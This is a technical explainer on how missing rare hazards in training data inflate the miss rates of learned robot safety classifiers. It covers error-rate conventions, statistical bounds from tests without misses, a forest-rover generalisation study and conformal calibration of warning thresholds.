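# Data coverage of rare hazards in learned safety classifiers for robots

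## How gaps in training data become missed hazards

A learned safety classifier is a model trained to label a robot's situation, planned action or predicted future as safe or hazardous. Robot builders have several names for these models. A hazard detector identifies dangers in the surroundings. A failure detector monitors the robot during a task and signals when the task is going wrong or is about to. A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces any that would lead to failure with a fallback. A warning system alerts a human. All of these models learn what counts as dangerous from recorded examples rather than from a complete written rule.

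Robot training data contains few examples of hazards, meaning situations that lead to harm or irrecoverable failure unless someone or something intervenes. Hazards are rare in ordinary operation, and staging one can injure people or wreck the robot. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that the people who collect robot data mostly gather and release successful expert demonstrations. They argue that a large volume of data is not enough unless it covers failures and rare events as well as successes. A coverage gap is a hazard type or condition that occurs in use but is absent or nearly absent from the data.

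### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

Sinha and colleagues mention several mistakes that a home robot tidying a kitchen should avoid, such as leaving a piece of plastic on the stove, leaving a blanket on a space heater and mixing bleach with ammonia. Before the robot puts anything down, its safety classifier uses the camera image and the planned placement to compute a score, which should be high for dangerous placements and low for harmless ones. If the score reaches a threshold that the engineers chose beforehand, the classifier labels the placement hazardous and the robot stops. Otherwise it goes ahead.

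The classifier can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a real hazard that it labels safe. A false alarm is a safe situation that it labels hazardous. Each has a rate:

miss rate = real hazards labelled safe ÷ all real hazards

false alarm rate = safe situations labelled hazardous ÷ all safe situations

When hazards are the positive class, the miss rate is the false negative rate and the false alarm rate is the false positive rate. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) defines them this way for robot warning systems. In its driver-alert example, a situation is unsafe if another car would actually come closer than a set distance without a warning, but the system must rely on a simulated forecast. The miss rate is calculated from the true outcomes, as the share of unsafe situations in which the driver got no warning.

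Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other, so a miss rate means little without the false alarm rate. Luo and colleagues point out that a system that always warns has a miss rate of zero but is useless. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) reports a less extreme case, in which one safety filter worked inside a world model, a learned model that predicts what the robot will observe after an action. The filter let through only 1.1 to 1.3% of the test hazards, but it also refused 42 to 44% of the safe actions.

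Researchers often compare classifiers without choosing a threshold by using the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots hazards caught against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hazard gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe case. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

### One error under several names

Papers use different terms for a missed hazard. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) treats "safe" as the positive class, so its false positive rate is the miss rate, the share of unsafe steps at which the model classified the robot's action as feasible. This rate ranged from 12.5 to 25.7% on three simulated tasks. Readers used to treating "unsafe" as the positive class would mistake these figures for rates of unnecessary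 stops.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) also counts unsafe episodes predicted as safe as false positives, and argues that avoiding false positives is crucial in high-risk settings. Under the convention of Luo and colleagues, this would mean issuing fewer warnings. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) uses both conventions. It first describes false negatives as the most dangerous threat to a safety monitor, because an unsafe state classified as safe can end in catastrophe, but a few sentences later it calls the same error a false positive.

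*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) reports a "false-safe rate", the fraction of the learned model's "safe" predictions after which the simulated robot goes on to violate its safety constraint. The miss rate divides by the number of real hazards instead, so the two rates can differ widely when hazards are rare. Suppose a robot meets 100,000 situations, of which 1,000 are hazardous, and its classifier labels 200 of the hazards and 90,000 of the harmless situations as safe. The miss rate is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%, while the false-safe rate is 200 out of 90,200, or about 0.2%.

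Published results show the same effect. On a simulated drone task, Keswani and colleagues report a miss rate of 25.7%, even though precision was 94.4%, meaning only 5.6% of the steps classified as feasible led to a violation. Derajić reports similar false-safe rates for two models, 1.07% for a simulated quadrotor and 1.17% for a landing rocket. But the model predicts about 92% of the quadrotor's sampled states to be safe and only about 24% of the rocket's, so real hazards are much rarer for the quadrotor. By a rough conversion, the share of real hazards missed is about 12% for the quadrotor and 0.4% for the rocket.

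| Source | Term in the source | What it divides by what | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | false negative rate | unsafe situations without a warning ÷ all unsafe situations | miss rate |
| Keswani and colleagues | false positive rate | unsafe steps classified as feasible ÷ all unsafe steps | miss rate |
| *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* | false positive rate | unsafe episodes predicted safe ÷ all unsafe episodes | miss rate |
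| *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* | accepted hazards | hazards let through ÷ all hazards, averaged over episodes | miss rate |
| Derajić | false-safe rate | violations among predicted-safe states ÷ all predicted-safe states | no direct equivalent |
| Derajić | false-unsafe rate | safe outcomes among predicted-unsafe states ÷ all predicted-unsafe states | no direct equivalent |

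### The overall miss rate is a sum over hazard types

A single miss rate is an average over hazards of very different kinds. Group them into hazard types, each a set of hazards alike in what makes them dangerous, so that every hazard belongs to exactly one type. If type k makes up a share q_k of the hazards that occur in use and the classifier misses a fraction m_k of that type, then

overall miss rate = q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + … + q_K m_K

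The shares depend on where the robot works, while the classifier's miss rates depend heavily on its training data.

Suppose the kitchen robot faces three types of hazard (the figures here are invented). Plastic on the stove accounts for 90% of hazards, and the classifier misses 1% of those cases. Blankets on heaters account for 9%, and the classifier misses 10% of them. Bleach with ammonia accounts for the last 1%. The training data contained no examples of this hazard, and the classifier misses 95% of cases.

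| Hazard type | In use | Test set without the chemicals | In use, after chemicals reach 10% of hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic on the stove | 90% × 1% = 0.90% | 90.9% × 1% = 0.91% | 81.8% × 1% = 0.82% |
| Blanket on a heater | 9% × 10% = 0.90% | 9.1% × 10% = 0.91% | 8.2% × 10% = 0.82% |
| Bleach with ammonia | 1% × 95% = 0.95% | none in the test | 10% × 95% = 9.50% |
| Overall miss rate | 2.75% | 1.8% | about 11% |

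The classifier's true miss rate is 2.75%. The chemicals make up only 1% of hazards but account for more than a third of the misses. A test set that, like the training data, lacks the chemicals gives a falsely low miss rate of 1.8%. If the robot moved to a household where people clean more, and the chemicals grew to 10% of hazards, the same classifier would miss about 11% of hazards, six times the test figure.

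Medical imaging offers a measured example of the same calculation. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays and had a radiologist sort the 643 fractures in the data by location and appearance. The model missed 1.9% of fractures overall, but 8.9% of cervical fractures and 10% of subtle ones. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the cases, so they account for about seven of the roughly twelve fractures the model missed. The overall miss rate doesn't show this because the common fracture types, on which the model was nearly perfect, dominate the average.

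### Too few hazards, missing types and incidental cues

A classifier can have a high miss rate because its training data contains too few hazards overall, lacks whole types of hazard, or shows hazards in a way that makes them recognisable only by some incidental feature. These problems often occur together, but they need different remedies.

Class imbalance, where the training data contains far fewer hazards than safe examples, lowers the probability of a hazard that a classifier assigns to an image. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a hazard equal the odds in the training data multiplied by how many times more common the image's features are among hazards than among safe scenes. Suppose hazards make up 1% of the training examples, and an image shows features 20 times as common among hazards. The odds are 20 × 1/99, a probability of about 17%, so a classifier with a 50% threshold labels the image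 safe. If the engineers duplicate the hazards until they fill half the training set, the same image gets odds of 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%, and the robot stops.

Duplicating or reweighting the hazard examples changes only the starting odds and leaves the factor of 20 unchanged. For a well-calibrated classifier, lowering the threshold would have much the same effect, including the extra false alarms. Imbalance is therefore a minor problem with known remedies, provided the few hazards in the data resemble the ones the robot will meet.

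The number of recorded hazards is also a poor measure of how much a classifier can learn from them. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes failure detectors for a physical robot that were trained on at most 11 failures of a stove task and 14 of a task with cups. They reached an AUROC of only 0.70 on the stove task and 0.60 on the cup task. To test whether the small number of failures was the cause, the researchers drew equally small samples from simulated runs of another robot model, and on those the detectors still reached a median AUROC of 0.86 to 1.00. The physical robot's detectors did worse because less of each failure was recorded. A human operator had stopped the robot soon after things went wrong, so only 9 to 14% of the frames, about two seconds, came after the failure began.

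Reweighting cannot correct for hazard types that are missing from the training data. In training, the model minimises a weighted sum of its errors. Type k contributes w_k × n_k × (average error on type k) to that sum, where n_k is the number of examples and w_k is the weight on each. If n_k is zero, the contribution is zero for every possible weight. Copying examples of other types doesn't help either, since a hundred copies of the stove examples add no examples of bleach.

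In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, and grouped the datasets by what was wrong with them. They measured worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the group it handles worst. Retraining the final classification layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy by 11.9 points where the main problem was class imbalance and by 8.1 points where it was incidental cues, but lowered it by 0.4 points where the test data had attributes entirely absent from training. Where attributes were present but rare in training, balancing the final layer produced no gain, and balancing the earlier layers raised accuracy by 1.1 points.

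The result for rare attributes suggests that there is no sharp line between "absent" and "nearly absent". *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) gives a theoretical reason. Ordinary training minimises the average error, and a very rare subclass hardly affects the average. For a family of simple linear models, the paper proves that accuracy on the worst subclass can fall toward zero in proportion to the rare subclasses' share of the data. For these models, a method that optimises for the worst subclass keeps accuracy on that subclass close to 100%. Such a method still needs some examples of the subclass, so it helps with rare types but not absent ones.

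In one experiment, Keswani and colleagues trained their system on only the 20% of recorded runs with the fewest safety violations, and it stayed within its safety limit on all three tasks. Because those runs still contained some violations, the researchers describe the experiment as a test of reduced rather than absent coverage. The result does not show that a robot can do without examples of danger.

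A classifier may still catch a type of hazard that was absent from its training data, though. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 77% on a dataset where the image backgrounds were new, and 28% on one whose test classes consisted of subtypes missing from training. The two datasets differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the intuition that a classifier can handle a familiar danger in a new setting more easily than a danger unlike any in its training data. Pretraining on larger and more varied image collections also consistently raised worst-group accuracy. How much a given gap matters needs to be measured, as in the test of the forest rover on a kind of obstacle it was not trained on.

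Incidental cues are features that accompany hazards in the data without making anything dangerous. If every plastic item on a stove in the training images were red, the classifier could score well by detecting red. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found this problem in a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. In the test data, 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, so the model performed worse on the untreated patients, who were the ones in danger.

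Robot data has its own cues, including how long an attempt has lasted. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared a published failure detector called FIPER with a timer that uses no sensors and raises an alarm once an attempt has lasted longer than successful attempts usually do. On a block-pushing task, the timer had a balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm) of 0.971, against 0.712 for FIPER. Both caught nearly every failure, but FIPER raised false alarms on 56% of the successful attempts and the timer on 6%.

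The timer's score comes from how the attempts were recorded. Successful attempts ended as soon as they succeeded, while every failed attempt on this task ran to the 38-step limit. In a separate test on 816 new episodes, Li and colleagues changed only the rule for ending an episode, and the timer's balanced accuracy rose from 0.500 to 0.965. They note that a robot can legitimately use elapsed time, and that a timer's high score does not prove that a given detector relies on duration. Still, a good score on such data is weak evidence that a detector can recognise a failure early. Among block-pushing attempts still running a quarter of the way to the limit, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.533, barely better than chance.

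Balancing the training data can weaken the influence of an incidental cue, but only if the data includes hazards without that cue. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) shows on a toy problem that cutting down the majority group breaks the link between cue and label, so the model relies on the feature that matters. Reweighting the groups also works if training stops early enough. If every hazard in the data has the cue, there are no examples without it to give more weight to, and their absence is another coverage gap.

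### Gaps in the test data

If a hazard type is missing from the training data, the classifier will probably miss it often, and engineers will see the high miss rate if the test data includes that type. If the type is in the training data but missing from the test data, the classifier may handle it well, but nobody has evidence either way. The dangerous case is a type missing from both, because the classifier will probably miss it often and engineers won't learn this from the test. This is also the likely case, because teams commonly split a single collection of recordings into training and test data, so any type missing from the collection is missing from both.

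In the extreme case, the test contains no hazards. On two of the five tasks for which Keswani and colleagues report error rates, no violations occurred in 20,000 evaluated steps each. The miss rate for these tasks is zero divided by zero, which they rightly leave undefined. Precision on both tasks is 1.000, so someone who read only that column would rank them as the best understood, even though the test provides the least information about misses on them.

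Finding the types of case in a test set that a model handles poorly takes effort. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to do it. Experts can draw up a fuller list of subtypes in advance and label the test data with them, but this finds only the subtypes on the list. They can also look for patterns in the model's errors, which is how the problem with chest drains was found. Finally, an algorithm can group similar cases so that people can compare error rates between the groups. On the chest X-rays, simple clustering produced a high-error group in which 17% of patients had a drain and a low-error group in which 84% did. On a second dataset, of limb X-rays, clustering did not separate the cases in a useful way.

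Later work such as *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) develops the automatic approach and compares it with what it describes as standard practice, splitting results by recorded attributes such as age and sex. For robots, the equivalent attributes would be site, weather or time of day. These methods can only sort cases in the test set, so a hazard type that nobody recorded will not appear in any cluster. Estimating how much of the danger comes from such unrecorded hazards is a separate problem, which the writers of road-vehicle safety standards have worked on.

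Collecting a better test set is hard for the same reason that training data is scarce. Sinha and colleagues call real-world safety testing unsafe by definition, as well as slow and costly, and conclude that much of the evidence must come from question-answering benchmarks, simulation and small numbers of physical trials. A simulator contains only the hazards someone thought to include, so testing in simulation does not solve the coverage problem.

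### What a test without misses can prove

A classifier that catches every hazard in its test has not shown a miss rate of zero. Suppose its true miss rate is p and the test contains n independent hazards. The probability that it catches all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

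Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n when n is reasonably large. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives upper limits of 13.9% after 20 robot trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. In a hazard test, catching all of 30 hazards is compatible with a miss rate of up to 9.5%, and catching all of 300 with a rate of up to 1%. Showing that the rate is below 5% requires at least 59 hazards, all caught. A single miss among 30 raises the limit from 9.5% to 14.9%.

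Luo and colleagues use a test on 30 hazards to explain why certifying a warning system in the ordinary way takes so many examples. A classifier that misses 5% of hazards would still catch all 30 about one time in five, so a perfect score cannot rule out that miss rate. Warning systems calibrated on a few dozen dangerous examples avoid this problem by providing a different kind of guarantee.

The bound applies to each hazard type separately, where n is the number of hazards of that type. Drug safety researchers have long used it this way. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in the field, recommends the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial and extends it to subgroups by age and gender. Suppose the kitchen robot's classifier catches every hazard in a test of 300, with hazard types in the same proportions as in the example.

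| Hazard type | Hazards in the test | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| All types together | 300 | 1.0% |
| Plastic on the stove | 270 | 1.1% |
| Blanket on a heater | 27 | 10.5% |
| Bleach with ammonia | 3 | 63.2% |

The overall limit of 1% on the miss rate holds as long as the mix of hazards stays the same as in the test. For chemicals alone, the classifier could miss well over half and still produce the same flawless result. Lowering the limit for chemicals to 1% through random collection would take about 30,000 hazards, because only one in a hundred is a chemical. Deliberately collecting 300 chemical cases takes far less work, but it requires knowing that this type of hazard exists.

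The bound is weaker in practice than it appears, for two reasons. First, it requires the hazards to be independent, and *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated through shared setups, operators or continuous operation. Three hundred video frames of one pan catching fire are closer to one hazard than to 300. Second, each limit holds with 95% confidence only by itself, so across 20 types one limit can be expected to fail. To make all the limits hold together with 95% confidence, an engineer can divide the 5% by the number of types. With ten types, 3/n then becomes about 5.3/n, so each type needs nearly twice as many hazards to reach the same limit.

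If the test includes no hazards of a given type, the formula gives no limit below 100% for that type, no matter how many hazards of other types the test includes.

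## A forest rover tested on a kind of obstacle it was not trained on

Researchers can measure how much a coverage gap hurts a classifier by deliberately leaving a hazard type out of the training data, then testing the classifier on it. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *GAFT* with images from a small wheeled rover that kept getting stuck in a forest. Classifiers that scored well on the obstacle type in their training data missed more than 96% of the hazard images of a second obstacle type that had been left out.

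### How the rover collected its hazards

The rover drove without trying to see obstacles, using a navigation method from *Blind-Wayfarer* (Xu, Zauner and Tarapore, 2025) designed for places where cameras and laser scanners fail. The robot follows a compass heading until it collides, tips or stops moving, then reverses, turns 30 degrees and probes for a way around. The two rovers in that paper's trials had only 30 and 41 mm of ground clearance. Momentum sometimes carried them onto fallen branches, where they flipped over or their wheels left the ground, and someone had to rescue them.

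Xu and colleagues counted an event as a hazard only if contact with an obstacle immobilised the rover and a person had to intervene. They then took the video frames from just before the rescue. Forty such runs gave 124 hazard frames. In 29 runs the obstacle was a long, pale fallen log (67 frames), and in 11 it was a short, dark woody stub (57 frames). The data also include 2,817 normal frames from stretches where the rover drove without interruption.

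Each hazard label records a real failure of the rover, which is better evidence than someone's opinion of what looks dangerous. A standing tree is conspicuous but easy to avoid, while a low log can lift the wheels of a rover that tries to drive over it. But each label applies to a whole frame and doesn't show which part of the image stopped the rover.

### Training on one obstacle, testing on the other

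In each test, the classifier trains on all the hazard frames of one type and a random half of the normal frames. It is then tested on the hazard frames of the other type and the remaining normal frames. The two types then swap roles. Xu and colleagues repeated this 50 times with new random halves and averaged the results from the two directions.

All the classifiers start from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model that learned from unlabelled pictures. Four of them use standard techniques that fine-tune such a model on the hazard frames by training a small number of added parameters. The scores are F2 values, which combine recall (the share of hazards caught, or one minus the miss rate) with precision (the share of alarms that were real hazards):

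F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

In counts, the score is 5 × hits ÷ (5 × hits + 4 × misses + false alarms), so a miss counts as much as four false alarms. It ranges from 0 to 1. Hazards make up 4.2% of the data, and random alarms on 4.2% of frames would score about 0.042.

| Classifier | F2 in cross-validation, type in training | F2, other type | Recall, other type | Precision, other type |
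|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, attention layers only | 0.944 | 0.004 | 0.3% | 6.9% |
| LoRA, attention and feed-forward layers | 0.952 | 0.014 | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| Visual prompt tuning | 0.853 | 0.012 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| AdaptFormer | 0.832 | 0.028 | 3.5% | 16.7% |
| DINOv2 without fine-tuning | not reported | 0.061 | 5.0% | 65.0% |

On the obstacle type they were not trained on, all four fine-tuned models scored below random guessing. They also scored below the unmodified DINOv2, so learning from real hazards of one type made the model worse at recognising the other. Depending on the technique, the fine-tuned models flagged only 0.05% to 1.5% of frames, and in 70 to 90% of the tests they caught no hazards.

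Class imbalance cannot explain this, because the study corrected for it twice. First, the researchers made 20 altered copies of each hazard frame in the training set. That turns 57 stub frames into 1,140, against about 1,400 normal frames. Second, every classifier used focal loss, a weighted version of the usual training error. If the classifier gives a hazard frame a hazard probability of p, the frame contributes

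0.75 × (1 − p)² × (−log p)

The first factor is 0.25 for a normal frame, so hazard frames get three times the weight. The squared term reduces the contribution of frames that the classifier already gets right. When p is 0.9, such a frame contributes 1% of what it would without the term. Neither correction helps with a hazard type that has no frames in the training data.

Part of the drop, however, may be due to new objects rather than a new type of obstacle. The cross-validation kept altered copies of the same frame together, but Xu and colleagues do not mention doing the same for frames from the same run. A stub run supplied about five frames on average, so a model could have been trained on one view of a stub and validated on another view of the same stub. The scores of 0.83 to 0.95 may therefore overstate how well these models would recognise a new log or stub. Training on some logs and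 testing on others would separate the two effects.

The results also depend on the threshold. The researchers set it where F2 was highest for the obstacle type in the training data, and used that setting for all the published results. A lower threshold would have caught more obstacles of the other type, but it is unknown how many more false alarms it would have caused.

### What the fine-tuned models may have learned

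Xu and colleagues suspect shortcut learning, a common name for reliance on incidental cues such as the chest drains in the X-rays. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) states the condition for it formally. Let u be the factors that matter for the task and v the ones that don't. Shortcuts arise when the two are not independent in the training data:

p(u, v) ≠ p(u) × p(v)

If logs are the only obstacles in the data, every low obstacle in front of the wheels has the same pale colour and texture, so a classifier can score well by responding to colour and texture alone.

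The model may instead have learned to recognise fallen logs properly, by shape as well as colour, without learning to classify stubs as similar hazards. Its concept of danger would then be too narrow, but it would not be relying on something incidental. Both explanations predict almost no alarms on stubs. Xu and colleagues say that their results fit reliance on scenario-specific cues but do not identify the cues or show that they caused the failures.

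Settling this would require changing one feature while leaving the danger in place, for example by staining the logs dark. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) ran experiments of this kind in a driving simulator for *Fail2Drive*. They tested complete driving models rather than hazard classifiers, and scored them from 0 to 100 on a combination of driving quality and success rate. When they removed the main warning sign from a construction site, one model's score fell from 33 to 0, although the site was still clearly visible to its camera and laser scanner. A second model, which received the exact position of every object from the simulator, fell from 100 to 0 when they removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign. These models had evidently learned to steer around signs and cones rather than around whatever blocks the lane.

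Researchers can also design training data to break such a link. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, taught a driving model to brake by inserting computer-generated pedestrians and cars into real street scenes. The model might have learned to brake at any trace of image editing, so for each of the 11,742 scenes with an object in the car's path, the researchers added one with the same kind of object off to the side, where braking was unnecessary. They then tested the model on 308 unedited images of a stationary vehicle ahead, changing only the car's reported speed. The share of safe plans rose from 7% before this training to 54% after it, so the braking did not depend on editing traces. The forest equivalent would be many normal frames with pale logs out of the rover's way.

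### Geometry in place of the missing hazards

Logs and stubs look different, but both stop the rover largely because they stick up a little from the ground just in front of it. Xu and colleagues build this knowledge into the model before training it on any hazard labels. Their method, Geo-Anchored Fine-Tuning (GAFT), needs ordinary forest images with a depth reading for each pixel. They used 15,223 such images from *ForEnt*, a dataset that Kirdwichai and Tarapore (2026) collected with a four-legged robot over about 1.7 km of forest.

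The first step turns each depth image into a map of nearby objects that stand above the ground. An algorithm fits a flat plane to the ground and calculates how far each pixel lies above it. Pixels between 5 and 50 cm above the plane and less than 5 m away get the value

exp(−0.3 × (distance − distance to the nearest point in the image))

with distances in metres. All other pixels get zero. An object at the nearest point has a value of 1, and one 2 m further off has a value of 0.55.

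DINOv2 divides an image into small patches and computes attention weights, which determine how much each patch contributes to its summary of the whole image. Combined across the model's layers, these weights form an attention map. To align this map with the depth map, GAFT trains a small set of added parameters to reduce the average squared difference between the two, so that low, nearby objects receive most of the attention weight.

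During the same training, an anchor penalises the model if its summary of an image drifts from the one the original DINOv2 would produce. In a smaller version of GAFT, cutting the anchor's weight from 0.05 to 0.001 reduced the average F2 from 0.26 to 0.06, about the level of DINOv2 without fine-tuning. The method depends on two kinds of prior knowledge, the geometry and what DINOv2 had already learned about images.

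Finally, the researchers freeze the model and train a simple linear classifier on the hazard frames of one obstacle type. This stage is still necessary because height alone does not make something dangerous. The rover can often drive through tall grass, for example. Once trained, the classifier needs only an ordinary camera.

GAFT raised recall on the unseen obstacle type to 36%, with a precision of 75% and an F2 of 0.376, averaged over ten training runs. Its F2 was 0.36 higher than that of LoRA fine-tuning with the same number of parameters (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.43). This is a large improvement for a method trained without any hazards of the tested type, but it still missed about 64% of them, far too many for a rover to rely on it.

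Results varied a good deal between the ten training runs, which differed only in their random starting point. The best run reached an F2 of 0.57, but a team in the field could not identify that run without test examples of the missing hazard type.

It is unclear how far the result extends beyond logs and stubs. The researchers fixed the height and distance limits before training on any hazard labels, so they did not tune them to the test. But both obstacles happen to fit the description "low, close and above the ground". A hole would get a value of zero on the depth map, and the alignment would push attention away from it. Such prior knowledge can replace missing examples only when the missing hazard fits the description. The study also did not compare its method with a simple rule that stops the rover for anything in the 5 to 50 cm band. That comparison would need new recordings, because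 the study's hazard images have no depth readings.

The evidence on the two obstacles is also limited, because the fifty repetitions reshuffle the same 40 runs without adding new forests or obstacles. By the formula for tests without misses, even a classifier that caught the hazard in all 11 stub runs could have a true miss rate of up to 24%. Nobody has yet used GAFT to steer a rover, either. A rover approaching a log records it in many frames and may need only one correct alarm to stop in time, so it might avoid more than 36% of obstacles. If the classifier misses the same log in every frame, the extra frames don't help. Measuring how many rescues the alarms prevent requires a trial in which they stop the rover.

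### Smaller drops in other studies

Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) also left out whole hazard types in *WAtcher*, but found a smaller drop in performance. Their detector checks a robot arm's planned movement before the arm carries it out. They trained it repeatedly, each time leaving out one family of hazards, such as collisions with the table or objects slipping from the gripper. The detector missed an average of 39% of the hazards in the omitted families, compared with about 15% of hazards in a broader validation set when it was trained on all families. Two rival detectors missed 48% and 52% of the hazards in the omitted families.

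Recall varied widely around the average. It was highest for table collisions, at 78% without any training examples of them, probably because the training data still contained collisions with other objects. Recall on gradual slips was only 44%, even though the detector had trained on objects released too early. The rover's classifiers had a harder task than either of these because they learned from a single hazard type, so they had no labelled examples of what different hazards have in common.

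Theodoridis and colleagues found a similar pattern in their braking experiment when they tested their driving model on animals standing in the road. Its training scenes had contained only pedestrians and cars. They compared the model's plan for each edited scene with its plan for the same scene without the object, and measured the increase in the share of safe plans. The increase was 41 percentage points for pedestrians and cars and 28 points for animals, compared with 0.1 points for animals before the extra training. About two thirds of the benefit carried over to animals, presumably because the model had to brake for something in the way in both cases.

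Training on failures can even be a disadvantage when the model is tested on different kinds of failure. In *RoboVAD*, Dura, Balmuş and Ionescu (2026) trained one model on successful robot-arm runs and examples of dropped objects and failed grasps, using focal loss with the same settings as the rover study. Its AUROC was 0.946 on those failure types and 0.690 on collisions and misplaced objects, which were new to it. A related model trained only on successful runs did much worse on the dropped objects and failed grasps (0.736) but better on the collisions and misplaced objects (0.796).

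## Warning systems calibrated on a few dozen dangerous examples

The forest rover's classifiers, trained on a few dozen hazard frames, learned little that carried over to a new obstacle. A few dozen hazards can be more useful for setting the alarm threshold of an existing classifier. Luo and colleagues first proposed a way to do this in September 2021. Their method keeps the average miss rate below a target ε with about 1/ε hazards, or about 20 for a target of 5%. The guarantee holds for any classifier, even a useless one, but only if future hazards come from the same mix as the recorded ones.

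### From 30 hazards to a threshold

The method is a form of conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from held-out examples so that the error rate on similar new examples stays below a limit. Suppose the makers of the kitchen robot have 30 recorded hazards that they did not use in training. They run the classifier on each hazard and set the threshold at the lowest of the 30 scores. The robot then stops for anything that scores at or above the threshold.

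A new hazard brings the total number of hazard scores to 31. If it comes from the same source as the other 30, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 31. The classifier misses the new hazard only if its score is below all the others, which has a probability of 1/31, or about 3.2%. Ties can only reduce the miss rate, because a score equal to the threshold also sets off the alarm.

This argument uses only the order of the scores, so it works however the classifier computes them. With n hazards and the threshold at the k-th lowest score, the average miss rate is at most k/(n + 1). For a target of ε, engineers can therefore choose

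k = ε(n + 1), rounded down

If k is zero, the dataset contains too few hazards, and only a system that always sounds the alarm is sure to meet the target. A 5% target needs at least 19 hazards, and a 1% target needs at least 99. Luo and colleagues recommend about 50% more than the minimum, or roughly 30 for a 5% target, to reduce false alarms.

The threshold does not depend on safe examples, so class imbalance does not affect the guarantee. When Luo and colleagues deleted safe examples to make hazards more common in their calibration data, the results barely changed.

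Engineers can also calibrate on successful runs alone, which limits the false alarm rate but not the miss rate. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), for example, describes a failure detector whose threshold comes only from normal runs of a two-armed robot. To limit misses, the calibration data must contain hazards. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates a robot's switch to a fallback on recorded runs in which the robot spilled a bottle.

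### The average and one particular set

The 3.2% is an average over all the sets of 30 hazards the engineers might have collected. They have only one set, and its lowest score may be unusually high. The formula for tests without misses also applies here, so at 95% confidence the true miss rate could be as high as 9.5%.

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) works out a similar case with a 10% target miss rate. With 30 hazards, the threshold is the third-lowest score. The miss rate averages 9.7% across calibration sets, but it exceeds 15% for about 15% of them and 20% for about 4%.

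Engineers who want 95% confidence that their own threshold misses at most 5% of hazards still need 59 hazards, as in an ordinary test, and must set the threshold at the lowest score among them. Luo and colleagues make the reduction from their method look larger by comparing it with a general-purpose bound that needs a number of hazards proportional to 1/ε², about 600 in this case. Compared with the exact figure of 59, accepting an average guarantee reduces the number of hazards needed by a factor of three.

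The guarantee also applies only to a threshold set using the calibration hazards. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, criticise three papers from 2024 that used conformal prediction to certify systems whose failure rate was already fixed. In the kitchen example, suppose the classifier outputs only "safe" (0) or "hazardous" (1). If it labels even one of the 30 calibration hazards safe, the lowest score is 0, and the robot stops for everything. The guarantee still holds, but it doesn't measure how often the classifier's own labels are wrong. Coppola and Mazo recommend using an ordinary confidence interval to estimate that error rate.

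Misses may also come in clusters. The guarantee covers each new hazard separately, and Luo and colleagues point out that this may be enough for a single driver, who rarely faces more than one collision, but not for the owner of a large fleet. They checked for clustering by measuring how much the miss rate varied between random splits of one driving dataset, and called the variance very low. But with a target miss rate of 4%, the variance was 0.0019, a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points. That is as large as the target itself, though some of the spread must come from the small number of hazards in each test.

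### What a poor score costs

A classifier that cannot tell hazards from safe situations still satisfies the bound on the miss rate. Its scores have the same distribution for both, so a threshold low enough to catch 95% of hazards also triggers the alarm in 95% of safe situations. Luo and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the score in one of their experiments with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within the bound, and the false alarm rate was between 90 and 95%.

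Having too few hazard examples can also force a high false alarm rate. Luo and colleagues prove that a warning system that uses only the order of the classifier's scores, calibrated on n hazard examples, must have a false alarm rate of at least 1 − (n + 1)ε to guarantee a miss rate of at most ε. With 30 examples and a 1% target miss rate, the false alarm rate is at least 69%, even for an excellent classifier.

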